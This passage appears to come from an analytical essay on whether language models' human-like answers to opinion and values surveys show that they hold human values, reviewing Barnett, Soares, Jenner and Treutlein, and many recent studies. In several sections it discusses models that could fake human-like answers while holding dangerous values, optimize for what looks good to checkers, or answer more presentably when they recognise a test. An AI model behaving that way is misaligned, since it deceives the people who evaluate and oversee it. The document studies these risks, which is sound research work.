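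Jenner and Treutlein argue that more data will not shrink d. The training signal in this example gives the same mark to "things are good" and "things look good to the people checking", so a million more judgments of the same kind would not help the AI tell them apart. They say that an AI that optimized for people's answers would not be safe, even if it had learned exactly how people would answer every possible comparison between outcomes.

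Jenner and Treutlein also dispute the lesson that Grace draws from faces. A face generator produces new samples that resemble its examples, but people will want AI to do things better than any human has done them, and no examples of that exist. The obvious substitute is to train a second network to score how face-like an image is, then search for the image with the highest score. They point out that with current systems, this "faciest" image is not a face.

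They do not explain why a generator that never searches for the highest score would have the same problem. If generators like this can do most useful work, Grace's comparison still holds. She says elsewhere in her essay that the market may prefer systems that stop well short of maximizing anything, partly because maximizers would often do things their users didn't want. Jenner and Treutlein answer that any system that reliably solves a hard enough problem must find new and strange ways to do it, whether or not it is a maximizer internally.

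On survey answers, though, the two sides make the same prediction. Opinion surveys cover familiar cases that ordinary people understand, where Jenner and Treutlein expect an AI's values to fit ours best. A model with values Grace would accept and a model with the flaw Jenner and Treutlein fear would probably both answer the European Social Survey as a person would.

### Barnett's claim about GPT-4

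In October 2023, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, made an argument based on what models like GPT-4 can tell people, not on what values they have. He claimed that GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and that in practice it did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. He thought this was substantial progress on what he called value identification.

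Barnett uses "value identification" to mean having an explicit function that returns the value of any outcome about as accurately as ordinary human judgment. He distinguishes this from understanding human values, because a system could understand them and still lie or say nothing when asked about an outcome. GPT-4 gives its judgments in plain text, so a programmer can use them. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the reply as an adequate substitute for the human value function.

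In the discussion that followed, he sketched how this might work. A language model would grade the results of another system's attempts at various tasks, and training would push that system towards higher grades. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that some strategy of this general kind would work for human-level AI, assuming a lot of engineering went into it and others solved several further problems.

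Those further problems include most of what people fear. Barnett claimed that one part of aligning AI, which many people had thought hard, had turned out to be much easier. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that alignment as a whole is easy. He accepted that nobody had solved the problem of making a system pursue the goal its trainers specify, and that superhuman systems would need something more, because strange bugs might appear when a human-level specification of our values is "optimized to the extreme". So he does not disagree with Jenner and Treutlein about extremes.

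One critic replied that anyone could already get human-level moral judgment by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever picked up. Nobody thinks that this solves part of the alignment problem, the critic argued, so GPT-4 doesn't either. The comparison is fair as far as quality goes, but a model is cheaper and faster than a stranger on the phone. It can grade millions of outcomes in a day, and a training run may need that many. This matters only if a shortage of judgments was the obstacle. In the sensor example it was not, because the model that grades the camera feeds can be fooled by the same fakes as the stranger.

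Barnett based his claim on the experience of talking to GPT-4. Surveys can test such claims more carefully. On current evidence, "about as well as an average person" is roughly right for the newest models on questions with set answers.

### How far should the answers move us?

We can put the disagreement into a single calculation. Let H be the hypothesis that a model has human-like values, meaning that its value system is inside Grace's region. Let D be the hypothesis that its values are dangerously different. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a piece of evidence E, in this case human-like survey answers:

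odds of H to D after E = odds before E × P(E given H) / P(E given D)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and a model with human-like values would answer like a human 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for refusals and odd habits. The result depends on how often a dangerous model would also answer like a human.

| Chance that a dangerous model answers like a human | Belief in human-like values after human-like answers | Belief after non-human answers |
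|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |

In the top row the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and belief rises from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51%. In the bottom row the ratio is about 3.2, and belief rises to 76%. If belief started at 10%, the same ratios would raise it to about 10.5% and 26%, respectively.

The figure of 90% would be right if training produced human-sounding answers almost regardless of a model's values. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and post-training rewards it for answers that people like, which rarely include monstrous opinions. A model that knew what people say, without sharing the values behind it, would therefore pass the survey. Grace's monster would also pass, because it has a motive to. A model with the flaw that Jenner and Treutlein describe would pass because the survey doesn't include the cases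 in which it goes wrong.

The figure of 30% would be right if the values that guide a model's actions also produced its answers, so that a serious defect usually showed up somewhere in a long enough questionnaire. There is some reason to think this, since people's values often affect their opinions, and most people couldn't fake someone else's opinions coherently for 143 questions. The four small models in Libovický's study could not give a human pattern of answers either, so a model can fail a test of the whole pattern.

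The share of models with bad values that would pass therefore depends on the model and on what "human range" means. If each answer is tested separately, even 90% is too low, because answers chosen by rolling a die would pass too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, so passing is almost no evidence about a model's values. If the whole pattern of answers is tested, the figure should be lower, though probably not as low as 30% for the strongest models, which are good mimics. Nobody has measured it, which would require building models with values known to be bad, giving them the survey, and counting how many passed.

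The right-hand column of the table shows what we would have learned if the answers had not been human-like. If GPT-4 had said that the best way to cheer up a lonely man is to sedate him, and had kept giving such answers however its developers trained it, nearly everyone would have taken this as bad news about AI. To be consistent, they must take its actual, sensible answers as good news. The update can be tiny, because passing a test that almost every model passes is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the top row, failure moves belief by 17 points and success by only one.

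A 100-question survey is closer to one observation than to 100, because a dangerous model that can predict how people would answer one question can also predict how they would answer the other 99. If each question had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, treating the answers as independent would wrongly give a combined ratio of more than 200 and raise belief in human-like values above 99%.

The calculation changes again if D includes two kinds of danger. Suppose half of D's probability is on crude errors, where the model has failed to learn ordinary human judgments and answers like a human only 10% of the time. The other half is on hidden errors, where the model's judgments are fine in familiar cases but bad elsewhere, and it answers like a human 95% of the time. After human-like answers, the probability of human-like values rises from 50% to 64%, that of crude errors falls from 25% to 3%, and that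 of hidden errors rises from 25% to 32%. Most of the reassurance comes from crude errors becoming less likely, so someone who never expected crude errors should be much less reassured.

### Who expected ordinary judgments to be hard to learn?

The answers count heavily against the expectation that ordinary human judgments are hard to learn from data. Many readers find that expectation in Yudkowsky's well-known *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In the story, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device called an Outcome Pump that makes any outcome you specify more likely. It can't interpret English, so you set it to increase the distance between your mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

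Yudkowsky then lists judgments that a safe wish would have to include. Would it be all right to save her if the family dog died as a result, or a convicted murderer? What if every copy of a Bach fugue were destroyed? He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A current chatbot gives sensible answers to all of these questions, and nobody had to write the answers down for it.

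Barnett thinks Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group, once considered this problem both hard and important. He cites a wiki entry that names the complexity of value as a central difficulty of value identification. He also cites Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods a room because nobody told it when to stop, a fairly realistic picture of AI.

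Yudkowsky rejects this reading. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay was never about what a superintelligent machine could predict or understand, and that its example isn't an AI. He says its point is how much information has to get into such a machine's preferences. Soares points to one of his early papers, whose abstract warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. Barnett replies that he never accused them of expecting AI to misunderstand people. He says they expected it to be hard to write down a usable function that matches human judgment, which he considers a different claim.

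Both sides can quote texts that support them. MIRI's writers said repeatedly, from early on, that understanding is not the same as caring. But they also spent a lot of time on stories in which the trouble starts with a badly specified goal, so a reader could reasonably conclude that they thought specification was a large part of the difficulty. Rob Bensinger, another of Yudkowsky's colleagues, conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted language ability like GPT-4's so early.

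The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a superintelligent AI that would learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky predicted that it would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. According to Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build such a machine, it would recognize expressions better than we do, and no tiny picture would fool it. Hibbard's confidence about recognition in familiar cases looks justified today, but that does not settle the larger dispute. Jenner and Treutlein's face-scoring network does well on ordinary photographs, yet the image it scores highest is not a face.

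Other people in the field did hold the expectation that has failed, or something close to it. One researcher who started in late 2017 later wrote that he had seen the task as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimize, with the fragility of value as a key challenge, and that this was "clearly wrong". But another, writing at the same time, repeatedly said that AI systems would be good at predicting which behaviour people would rate highly long before they became catastrophically dangerous. He worried instead about systems that propose actions too complicated for people to evaluate, and about systems that behave well only until they no longer have to.

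## Do survey answers show what a model values, or what it knows people say?

A system can predict which behaviour people will rate highly without being inclined to behave that way. A historian can explain what an inquisitor would have thought of a heretic without wanting to punish heretics. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have good reason to learn what people care about, since people might interfere with its plans. A language model's human-like answers could also come from this kind of knowledge, in which case they would be a poor guide to what the model would do.

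### Knowing a value and having it

The objection is that pretraining rewards a network for knowing about human values but not for sharing them. A person can fully understand a paperclip maximizer's goals without sharing them, and a text predictor might understand human values in the same way. Its knowledge also comes from what people write, which doesn't always reflect what they want. It may repeat the prevailing theory of human values even if other text has given it evidence that the theory is wrong.

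Barnett proposes training a second system on a model's judgments. This avoids the problem only for the first model, because the second system must still learn to pursue what the judgments reward.

A more direct reply starts from how models are trained. After pretraining alone, a network can continue a document in almost anyone's voice, from a nurse's to a terrorist's. Post-training makes one voice the default, that of a helpful assistant with moderate opinions. The same network then writes the assistant's survey answers, its advice to a worried parent and, if developers connect it to other software, the commands that send emails or delete files. According to this reply, there is no second agent with its own plans behind the character. If the network keeps predicting what a decent assistant would do, and its predictions become actions, it acts as a decent assistant would. Whether it "really"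 cares makes no practical difference as long as it stays in character.

This is a good reply if post-training firmly establishes one character and the character that answers questions is also the one that acts, but neither condition is certain.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 basic values. Among people, these values correlate in a regular pattern. For example, someone who cares a lot about dominating others is unlikely to care as much about looking after them. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers did not show this pattern. When the researchers told the models to answer as a person with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, and changed the value from run to run, the correlations closely resembled those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural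 groups.

The models had therefore learned how values fit together in many kinds of people, which supports the objection. But their failure with an ordinary prompt is not evidence that the default character lacks values. As in Libovický's study, differences between runs of one model need not look like differences between people.

*Values in the Wild*, by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the default character in ordinary use. They sampled conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which a good reply depended on judgment more than facts. A Claude model labeled the values stated or implied in each reply, and human reviewers who checked a sample judged 98.8% of the labels accurate. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Other values depended on the subject, such as "healthy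 boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events. Claude strongly resisted what the user wanted in 3.0% of conversations, usually in response to requests that probably broke Anthropic's rules.

These values fit the aims of Claude's training, to be helpful, honest and harmless, as the post-training reply predicts. It is reassuring that the trained character also appears outside surveys. But Huang and colleagues infer values from patterns in the replies and make no claim about the model's inner properties. Most of the conversations also gave Claude little opportunity to behave badly, so we would need to know more before trusting it in situations where it could do more harm.

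### Are the answers stable?

If a model's answers depend on the order of the options, they are evidence of neither its values nor its knowledge of people. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from an American census survey. All the models showed a substantial bias linked to the letter A, and most favoured it. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked whether someone has given birth in the past year. It gives a probability of 82% to "A. Yes", but when the two options are swapped, it gives 80% to "A. No".

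When each model's answers were averaged over the possible orders of the options to remove the bias from their order, models with no post-training split their probability almost evenly on every question. Post-trained models' answers varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census results. Even the version of GPT-4 that came closest to the human populations gave answers nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

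This finding undermines some of the earliest results on whose opinions models share. Santurkar and colleagues reported that models without post-training best matched moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these groups' answers are the closest to an even split. Any respondent who answers at random will therefore seem to agree with them, just as the die in the second section came out close to its population.

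The census questions are a slightly unfair test because they ask for facts such as a person's sex or health insurance. A model has neither, so an even split is arguably the most sensible answer. However, on the opinion surveys used in earlier studies, the researchers again found that models seemed closest to the groups with the most evenly divided answers.

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to write roughly 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, such as euthanasia and Thanksgiving. They checked whether a model kept its position when they reworded or translated a question, asked a related one, or let the model reply at length. They also gave questions on controversial American topics to 165 people, of whom 81 answered several wordings of the same question and 84 answered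 related questions on one topic.

Models with 34 billion parameters or more were about as consistent as the people, or more consistent. On a scale from 0 (no change in position) to about 0.46, the average inconsistency across related questions was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for Llama 3. Like people, Llama 3 was more consistent on some topics than others. Its inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

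The version of Llama 3 without post-training scored 0.12, an even more consistent result, but part of that consistency may come from giving every answer about the same probability. The measure compares the probabilities a model gives to each answer, so a model that always splits them evenly counts as perfectly consistent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found nearly even splits in models without post-training.

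Moore and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value. A model that always gives the answer it predicts a reasonable person would give would pass all four of their tests, whatever its own aims.

More recent models often answer more consistently than people do. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer surveys, usually with a profile of the person to imitate. When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. The models ranged from 54% for Qwen to 99% for Gemma, and seven of the nine were more consistent than people. On reworded questions from Moore and colleagues' dataset, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, Llama 4 Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%.

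The order of the options still affected some models. When the researchers reversed the options for a question about interest in politics, the share choosing one particular answer fell by about 4.4 percentage points among people, 0.3 points for the OpenAI model and 10.6 points for Mistral. A model could also repeat its answers and still be confused. Llama 4 Scout repeated its answers about 93% of the time, but it endorsed two opposite statements about its assigned personality 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people. When Gemma had to rate the item "Tell the truth", it replied in 478 of 512 attempts by asking for a phrase to rate, apparently because it took the item for an instruction.

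Consistent answers mostly help in finding out what a model values, since a preference that changed with a question's wording would hardly count as a value. The layout effects found in 2024 are a strong reason to distrust older results and weaker models, but they are a much smaller problem for the best models of 2026. Consistent answers could still come from either stable values or stable knowledge of what answer is expected.

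### Ratings and paragraphs about human rights

A model can be consistent within one format but change its position in another. This matters because surveys almost always use fixed answer choices, while people who use a model mostly read paragraphs. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*

GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They cover 24 articles, with a mild and a severe restriction of each, in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. In one scenario, the government puts hurricane victims in shelters, makes them wear wristbands that track their movements, and searches their phones. It argues that these measures prevent disease and crime and help distribute aid fairly. Translations into seven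 other languages brought the total to 1,152 scenarios.

The researchers put these to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model gave a rating from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). It also answered in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. To check the scoring, two graduate students scored 100 of the paragraphs. One student's scores matched GPT-4.1's exactly on 80% of them and came within one point on 97%. The other's matched exactly on 62% and came within one point on 98%.

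For a human comparison, four computer science graduate students rated 20 of the English scenarios. None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students on the rating scale, but nine did in the paragraphs. Most of the nine accepted restrictions more readily than the students, but Claude Sonnet 4 accepted them less readily. The table gives the gap between the model's average and the students' average for five models.

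| Model | Gap on the rating scale | Gap in paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 (significant) |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.04 | +0.47 (significant) |
| Mistral Medium 3 | +0.39 | +0.28 (significant) |
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 (significant) |

The models seem to match people in the format that surveys use but depart from them when writing freely. This would seriously weaken the survey evidence if it held up, but the human half of the comparison, which Samway and colleagues call exploratory, is very weak.

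The four students barely agreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same rating 21% of the time, compared with about 19% if each student's 20 ratings were shuffled at random among the scenarios. One student never chose "strongly endorse", and another chose it for 40% of the scenarios. With only four people, the average rating for a scenario depends largely on who took part.

A gap can also be large without being statistically significant. Mistral Medium 3 was further from the students on the rating scale than in its paragraphs, but only the paragraph gap was significant. A significance test compares the size of a gap with how much it varies from scenario to scenario, so a large gap that varies a lot can fail while a smaller, steadier one passes. For two of the nine models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3, the paragraph gaps meet the usual 5% threshold but would fail the stricter one that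 the researchers set elsewhere for tests on all 11 models at once.

The students, moreover, gave only ratings, so the paragraph comparison compares GPT-4.1's reading of a model's prose with a number that a person chose directly. People might also sound more or less permissive in a paragraph than on a scale, and the researchers would have to ask people to write paragraphs to find out.

A model can also differ significantly from the human average and still fall within the range of individual people's averages. The students' averages ran from 2.10 to 3.60. Even when judged on their paragraphs, ten of the 11 models fall between the strictest student and the most permissive one. The exception is Llama 4 Maverick, which is slightly outside that range at about 3.71.

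These doubts don't apply to the effect of the format on the models themselves, which doesn't depend on the students. On the same 20 scenarios, the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, was 0.22 on the rating scale and 0.44 in paragraphs. From ratings to paragraphs, Claude Sonnet 4 moved down by about three quarters of a point, and Llama 4 Maverick moved up by about 0.6. The two models were about a tenth of a point apart in the ratings and nearly a point and a half apart in the paragraphs.

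Across the full set of scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi, although the content was the same. Samway and colleagues also tried short instructions that cast the model as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the choice of instruction moved the average model by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. With the government-authority instruction, Gemma 3 went from 2.27 to nearly 5, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4.

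Post-training therefore seems to fix a character much more firmly in some models than in others. The result for Gemma 3 is less damning than it may seem, since a person who agreed to play a champion of state power would also endorse nearly everything, whatever their own opinions. But that person would know when the performance was over, whereas a company may give a deployed model such an instruction and leave it in place for months.

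### Models that recognize a test

People tend to describe themselves more flatteringly when they know that someone is assessing them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report, in their review of earlier research, that language models similarly give more socially desirable answers to personality questions when they can infer that they are taking a test.

This could happen without any intention to deceive. Training text includes many questionnaires and much advice on how to come across well in them, and post-training favours presentable answers. Surveys are especially prone to this problem because few users send a chatbot a numbered statement with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A model that answers more carefully when it recognizes this format will look better in surveys than in everyday use. In the last section's likelihood calculation, this would raise the chance that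 a model with bad values passes the survey, so a pass would be weaker evidence of good values.

It is harder to judge how large the effect is on moral or political questions, since the finding concerns personality scales. Someone could measure it by asking each question twice, once as a survey item and once hidden in an ordinary request, perhaps for help with a letter to a newspaper. *Values in the Wild* largely avoids the problem by using conversations with real users, but Huang and colleagues did not compare them with Claude's answers to a survey.

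### From stated values to choices

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes even candid answers from the actions of agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act. A questionnaire briefly describes an imaginary situation and asks what should happen, whereas an agent has tools and may cause harm directly. The paper exempts from its criticism the use of questionnaires to measure how well a model predicts people's moral judgments. Questionnaires are thus a reasonable test of what a model knows people say, and the dispute is over whether they show anything more.

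One way to get closer to how a model acts is to compare the values it says it puts first with those its choices favour. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) does this with risky dilemmas, each offering two courses of action that serve different values. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other, and many such results produce a ranking, as they do for chess players. The paper compares this ranking with the one the model gave when asked about its values directly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in the ranking based on their choices.

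With so few values to rank, correlations of this size are hard to tell from zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two rankings were largely unrelated than that the models preferred the opposite of what they claimed. The models' choices were also more consistent than their stated values. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for its choices and 0.550 for its stated values, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629. This suggests that the models had fairly stable tendencies that direct questions measured poorly.

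The measured mismatch between a model's stated values and its choices depends partly on how the researcher designs the test. Most such tests force the model to pick one of two options, even if it has no real preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) sometimes let models give a neutral answer instead. Allowing neutral answers when models stated their values filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones agreed much better with the models' forced choices in concrete scenarios. When neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios, many models kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the agreement fell to about zero or below. The paper also tested whether reminding a model of its own stated ranking before it chose would make it follow that ranking. This did not work reliably across 16 values, which is some evidence against the idea that a model's professed values guide its choices.

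In all these tests, the "action" is still a written option. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which covers 12 countries and 11 social topics, also has models choose between a written action that agrees with a value and one that does not. A model that picks the honest option in a story is still answering a question, though a more concrete one.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a set of behavioural tasks. One was a card game that measures appetite for risk. The others tested whether a model gives in to social pressure, whether its stated confidence is honest, and whether it sorts words and groups of people by stereotype. Before each task, the models answered questions about what they intended to do in it, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully. The researchers ran each model under 54 slightly different settings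 and checked whether runs with stronger stated intentions also showed more of the matching behaviour.

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, they often did. Leaving out the stereotype task, the average correlation was 0.40. It was highest for honesty, at 0.67, and lowest for the card game, at 0.22. Models differed widely, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the stereotype task, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more biased sorting, at −0.59. (Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a reversal here, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same thing.)

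When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the link between a model's answers and its behaviour disappeared for most models. The link remained in the stereotype task, where behaviour was almost identical across conversations, and partly in the honesty task. It disappeared in the test of yielding to social pressure, where a model's behaviour in one conversation did not predict its behaviour in another. Telling the models to adopt a detailed persona made their self-descriptions more stable across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those descriptions.

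Much of the agreement within a conversation was therefore probably due to the model staying consistent with text it could still see. This is a problem for surveys, because a model normally does its work in a different conversation from the one in which it answered the survey. However, the measure would also give a poor score to a model with completely fixed values, because its runs would barely differ.

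*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in everyday work. The researchers ran 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, three times on each of 86 tasks, such as planning a trip. They recorded 23 habits, for example whether a model asks questions before it starts or admits that it has changed one of the user's requirements. A model's habits were recognizable even when its profile came from entirely different tasks, and training it on another model's work changed only part of that profile. But when the models were asked how they usually behave, their answers matched their most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits. That is better than guessing, at least for habits with three or four possible categories, but too unreliable to replace watching the models work. Most of these habits have little to do with morals, so the study tells us more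 about how well models can describe themselves than about whether their values are good.

### How well do people's answers predict what they do?

People's stated preferences often differ from their choices too. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), another comparison of what models claim and what they choose, notes that economists and marketing researchers have long known this. What people report tends to reflect their ideals or what sounds good, while their choices also reflect circumstances and cost.

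Kocielnik and colleagues report that people's intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47, while the correlation between a broad personality trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Squaring these correlations shows that specific intentions account for about 22% of the differences in behaviour, and broad traits usually for 4% or less. The models' correlation of 0.40 within one conversation is close to the human figure for specific intentions. For broad traits, the models' correlations were at best between 0.06 and 0.07, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

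People's actions also differ from what they say, so a similar gap in models is therefore not proof that they have no values. The models' gap does seem to be wider when their earlier answers are no longer in the conversation. A person is still the same person days after filling in a questionnaire, even if she has forgotten her answers. Some of the models' behaviour was equally stable, but some of it depended almost entirely on what was in the conversation at the time.

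Opinion surveys mostly ask about broad attitudes, such as how important religion is or how far the government should go to reduce inequality. These attitudes are probably more like personality traits than specific intentions, and if so, they would only weakly predict any particular action, even in humans. Even if a model's answers matched a real person's on every question, we still couldn't predict most of what the model would do.

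## Do answers to familiar questions predict choices in unfamiliar ones?

Researchers who compare a model's answers with its behaviour mostly use ordinary situations, such as planning a trip or turning over cards. The fragility argument is about decisions nobody has yet had to make. An AI that steered the long-run future would have to settle questions that people have little experience with and often no opinion about. A model could therefore match people on every existing survey and still choose badly on those questions.

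### What the surveys ask

The World Values Survey asks whether most people can be trusted and whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. It also asks people to rate how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. The European Social Survey asks whether the government should reduce differences in income. The Pew question that Durmus and colleagues used, about choosing between a good democracy and a strong economy, is typical of international polls.

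Questions like these let researchers compare societies and follow them over decades. They work because nearly everyone has faced the issue in a marriage, a job or an election. Survey designers have good reason to leave out questions on which most people have no opinion, because the answers would be mostly noise.

This filter removes most of the decisions that matter for the fragility argument. The standard surveys don't ask whether a thousand copies of one computer program should have a thousand votes, or whether anyone may delete them. They don't ask people to choose between ten billion excellent lives and a trillion barely worth living. Their policy questions concern taxes, borders and schools, which a later government can change, rather than decisions that would bind every later generation. They ask how people want their country governed, but not who, if anyone, should control everyone's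 future.

A choice can be off-distribution without being extreme. For example, someone might ask an AI to decide one of these questions, and the AI might answer without searching a vast number of outcomes for the best one. Answers to familiar questions may be a poor guide even without strong optimization, which adds further problems.

### Why agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence

In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that moral theories agree about everyday life because people fitted them to everyday life. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) quotes the central passage. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. Few people would have accepted a theory with different conclusions about these cases. We should therefore expect the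 theories to agree on them even if they have little else in common.

Alexander's simplest example is the word "happy". A child hears that a millionaire with a loving family must be happy and that a prisoner in chronic pain must be unhappy. These examples don't settle whether happiness is satisfaction with one's life or a lot of pleasant feeling, so two children might learn different concepts. They would agree that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans, but they might disagree about whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans. Nordic countries score highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives, and Latin American countries score highest when the questions are about positive emotions. Alexander suggests that two people could agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never discover that they mean slightly different things by it.

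A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice of questions. Suppose one agent always prefers the option with more life satisfaction and another always prefers the option with more pleasant feeling. Take pairs of options in which the differences on these two measures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The two agents prefer the same option with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

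| Correlation between the two measures | How often the two agents agree |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 33% |

The agents' values are the same in every row, and only the options differ. If a survey draws its questions from cases in which satisfaction and pleasure go together, the two agents will agree at least 90% of the time. That figure depends as much on the questions as on the agents. It rules out some possibilities, such as an agent that prefers misery, which would score close to zero, but it doesn't show which of the two measures an agent cares about.

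The argument clearly applies to language models. Their training text includes an enormous number of settled cases, and the raters in post-training mostly judge answers to ordinary requests. Many different value systems would fit all this data, so accidents of training could decide which one a model ends up with. Unlike the child, a model is also trained on philosophers' arguments about strange cases, including Alexander's. These arguments provide more evidence, though philosophers disagree about such cases more often than they agree on an answer.

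Alexander doubted that moral disagreement grows gradually, as the table might suggest. The person with the strongest grip usually has a fairly strong arm too, so those two measures stay related even at the extremes. But the believer would find Alexander's example of a utilitarian ideal, a universe full of drugged rats, abominable rather than second best. He compared moral theories to railway lines that share several stations and then run to opposite ends of the map. If people and models differ in this way, high agreement on familiar questions is almost no evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones.

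### What counts as human values?

Nate Soares made a related objection to Barnett, whose *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* treated GPT-4's sensible moral judgments as progress on specifying human values. Soares accepted that a model can work out that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He said the hard part is picking out concepts that would still be good if a powerful system optimized for them. In his view, human-level answers to any number of ethical dilemmas would not reveal those concepts.

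Barnett thought this underestimated GPT-4, which he said grasps moral nuances far subtler than the ambulance case. He claimed that if ordinary people can pick out concepts that are safe to optimize, GPT-4 nearly can too. He asked Soares to name something in this area that people could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028.

Soares replied that ordinary people can't do it either, at least not directly. He said sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing a machine at whatever they would find worthwhile after much better thought, but even this would have to be set up correctly. He did not expect a model trained only on text from before 1990 to come up with such an indirect proposal if asked what superintelligent machines should do, though he said this prediction was only loosely connected to the ability in question.

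The two men therefore disagree more about whether matching people is enough than about how well models do it. If Soares is right, answers within the human range don't show that a model has the required ability, because most people would give such answers without having it.

Another participant thought the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations, which GPT-4 or a stranger in the street can tell you. Soares and his colleagues meant something closer to values on reflection. The commenter thought that working these out would require new moral ideas and arguments, a task about as hard as making scientific discoveries and far beyond GPT-4. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when he wrote that no training data could fully mark out a category like "good", because people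 haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them first.

Barnett accepted part of this distinction. He agreed that an AI running the world on our behalf would need the second kind of values, but argued that one with a limited task, such as curing a disease without harmful side effects, would need much less. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended building the limited kind first. This seems right. The side effects of a medical project are mostly things that people already recognize as bad, so a model that shares people's judgments about familiar cases has much of what it needs. For an AI that will decide how trillions of future beings live, survey answers cover only a small and unrepresentative part of the decisions it would make.

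The commenter also doubted that it is coherent to talk about the values people would hold on reflection. If reflection would not lead people to any particular values, there is no correct answer for a model to miss, and the objection to surveys is weaker.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible events. Many were mundane, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook. Others were events that pollsters don't ask about, such as Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which state of the world each model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

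From these choices they estimated a value function. They assumed that a model's utility for an event x, which is the worth it assigns to x, varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )
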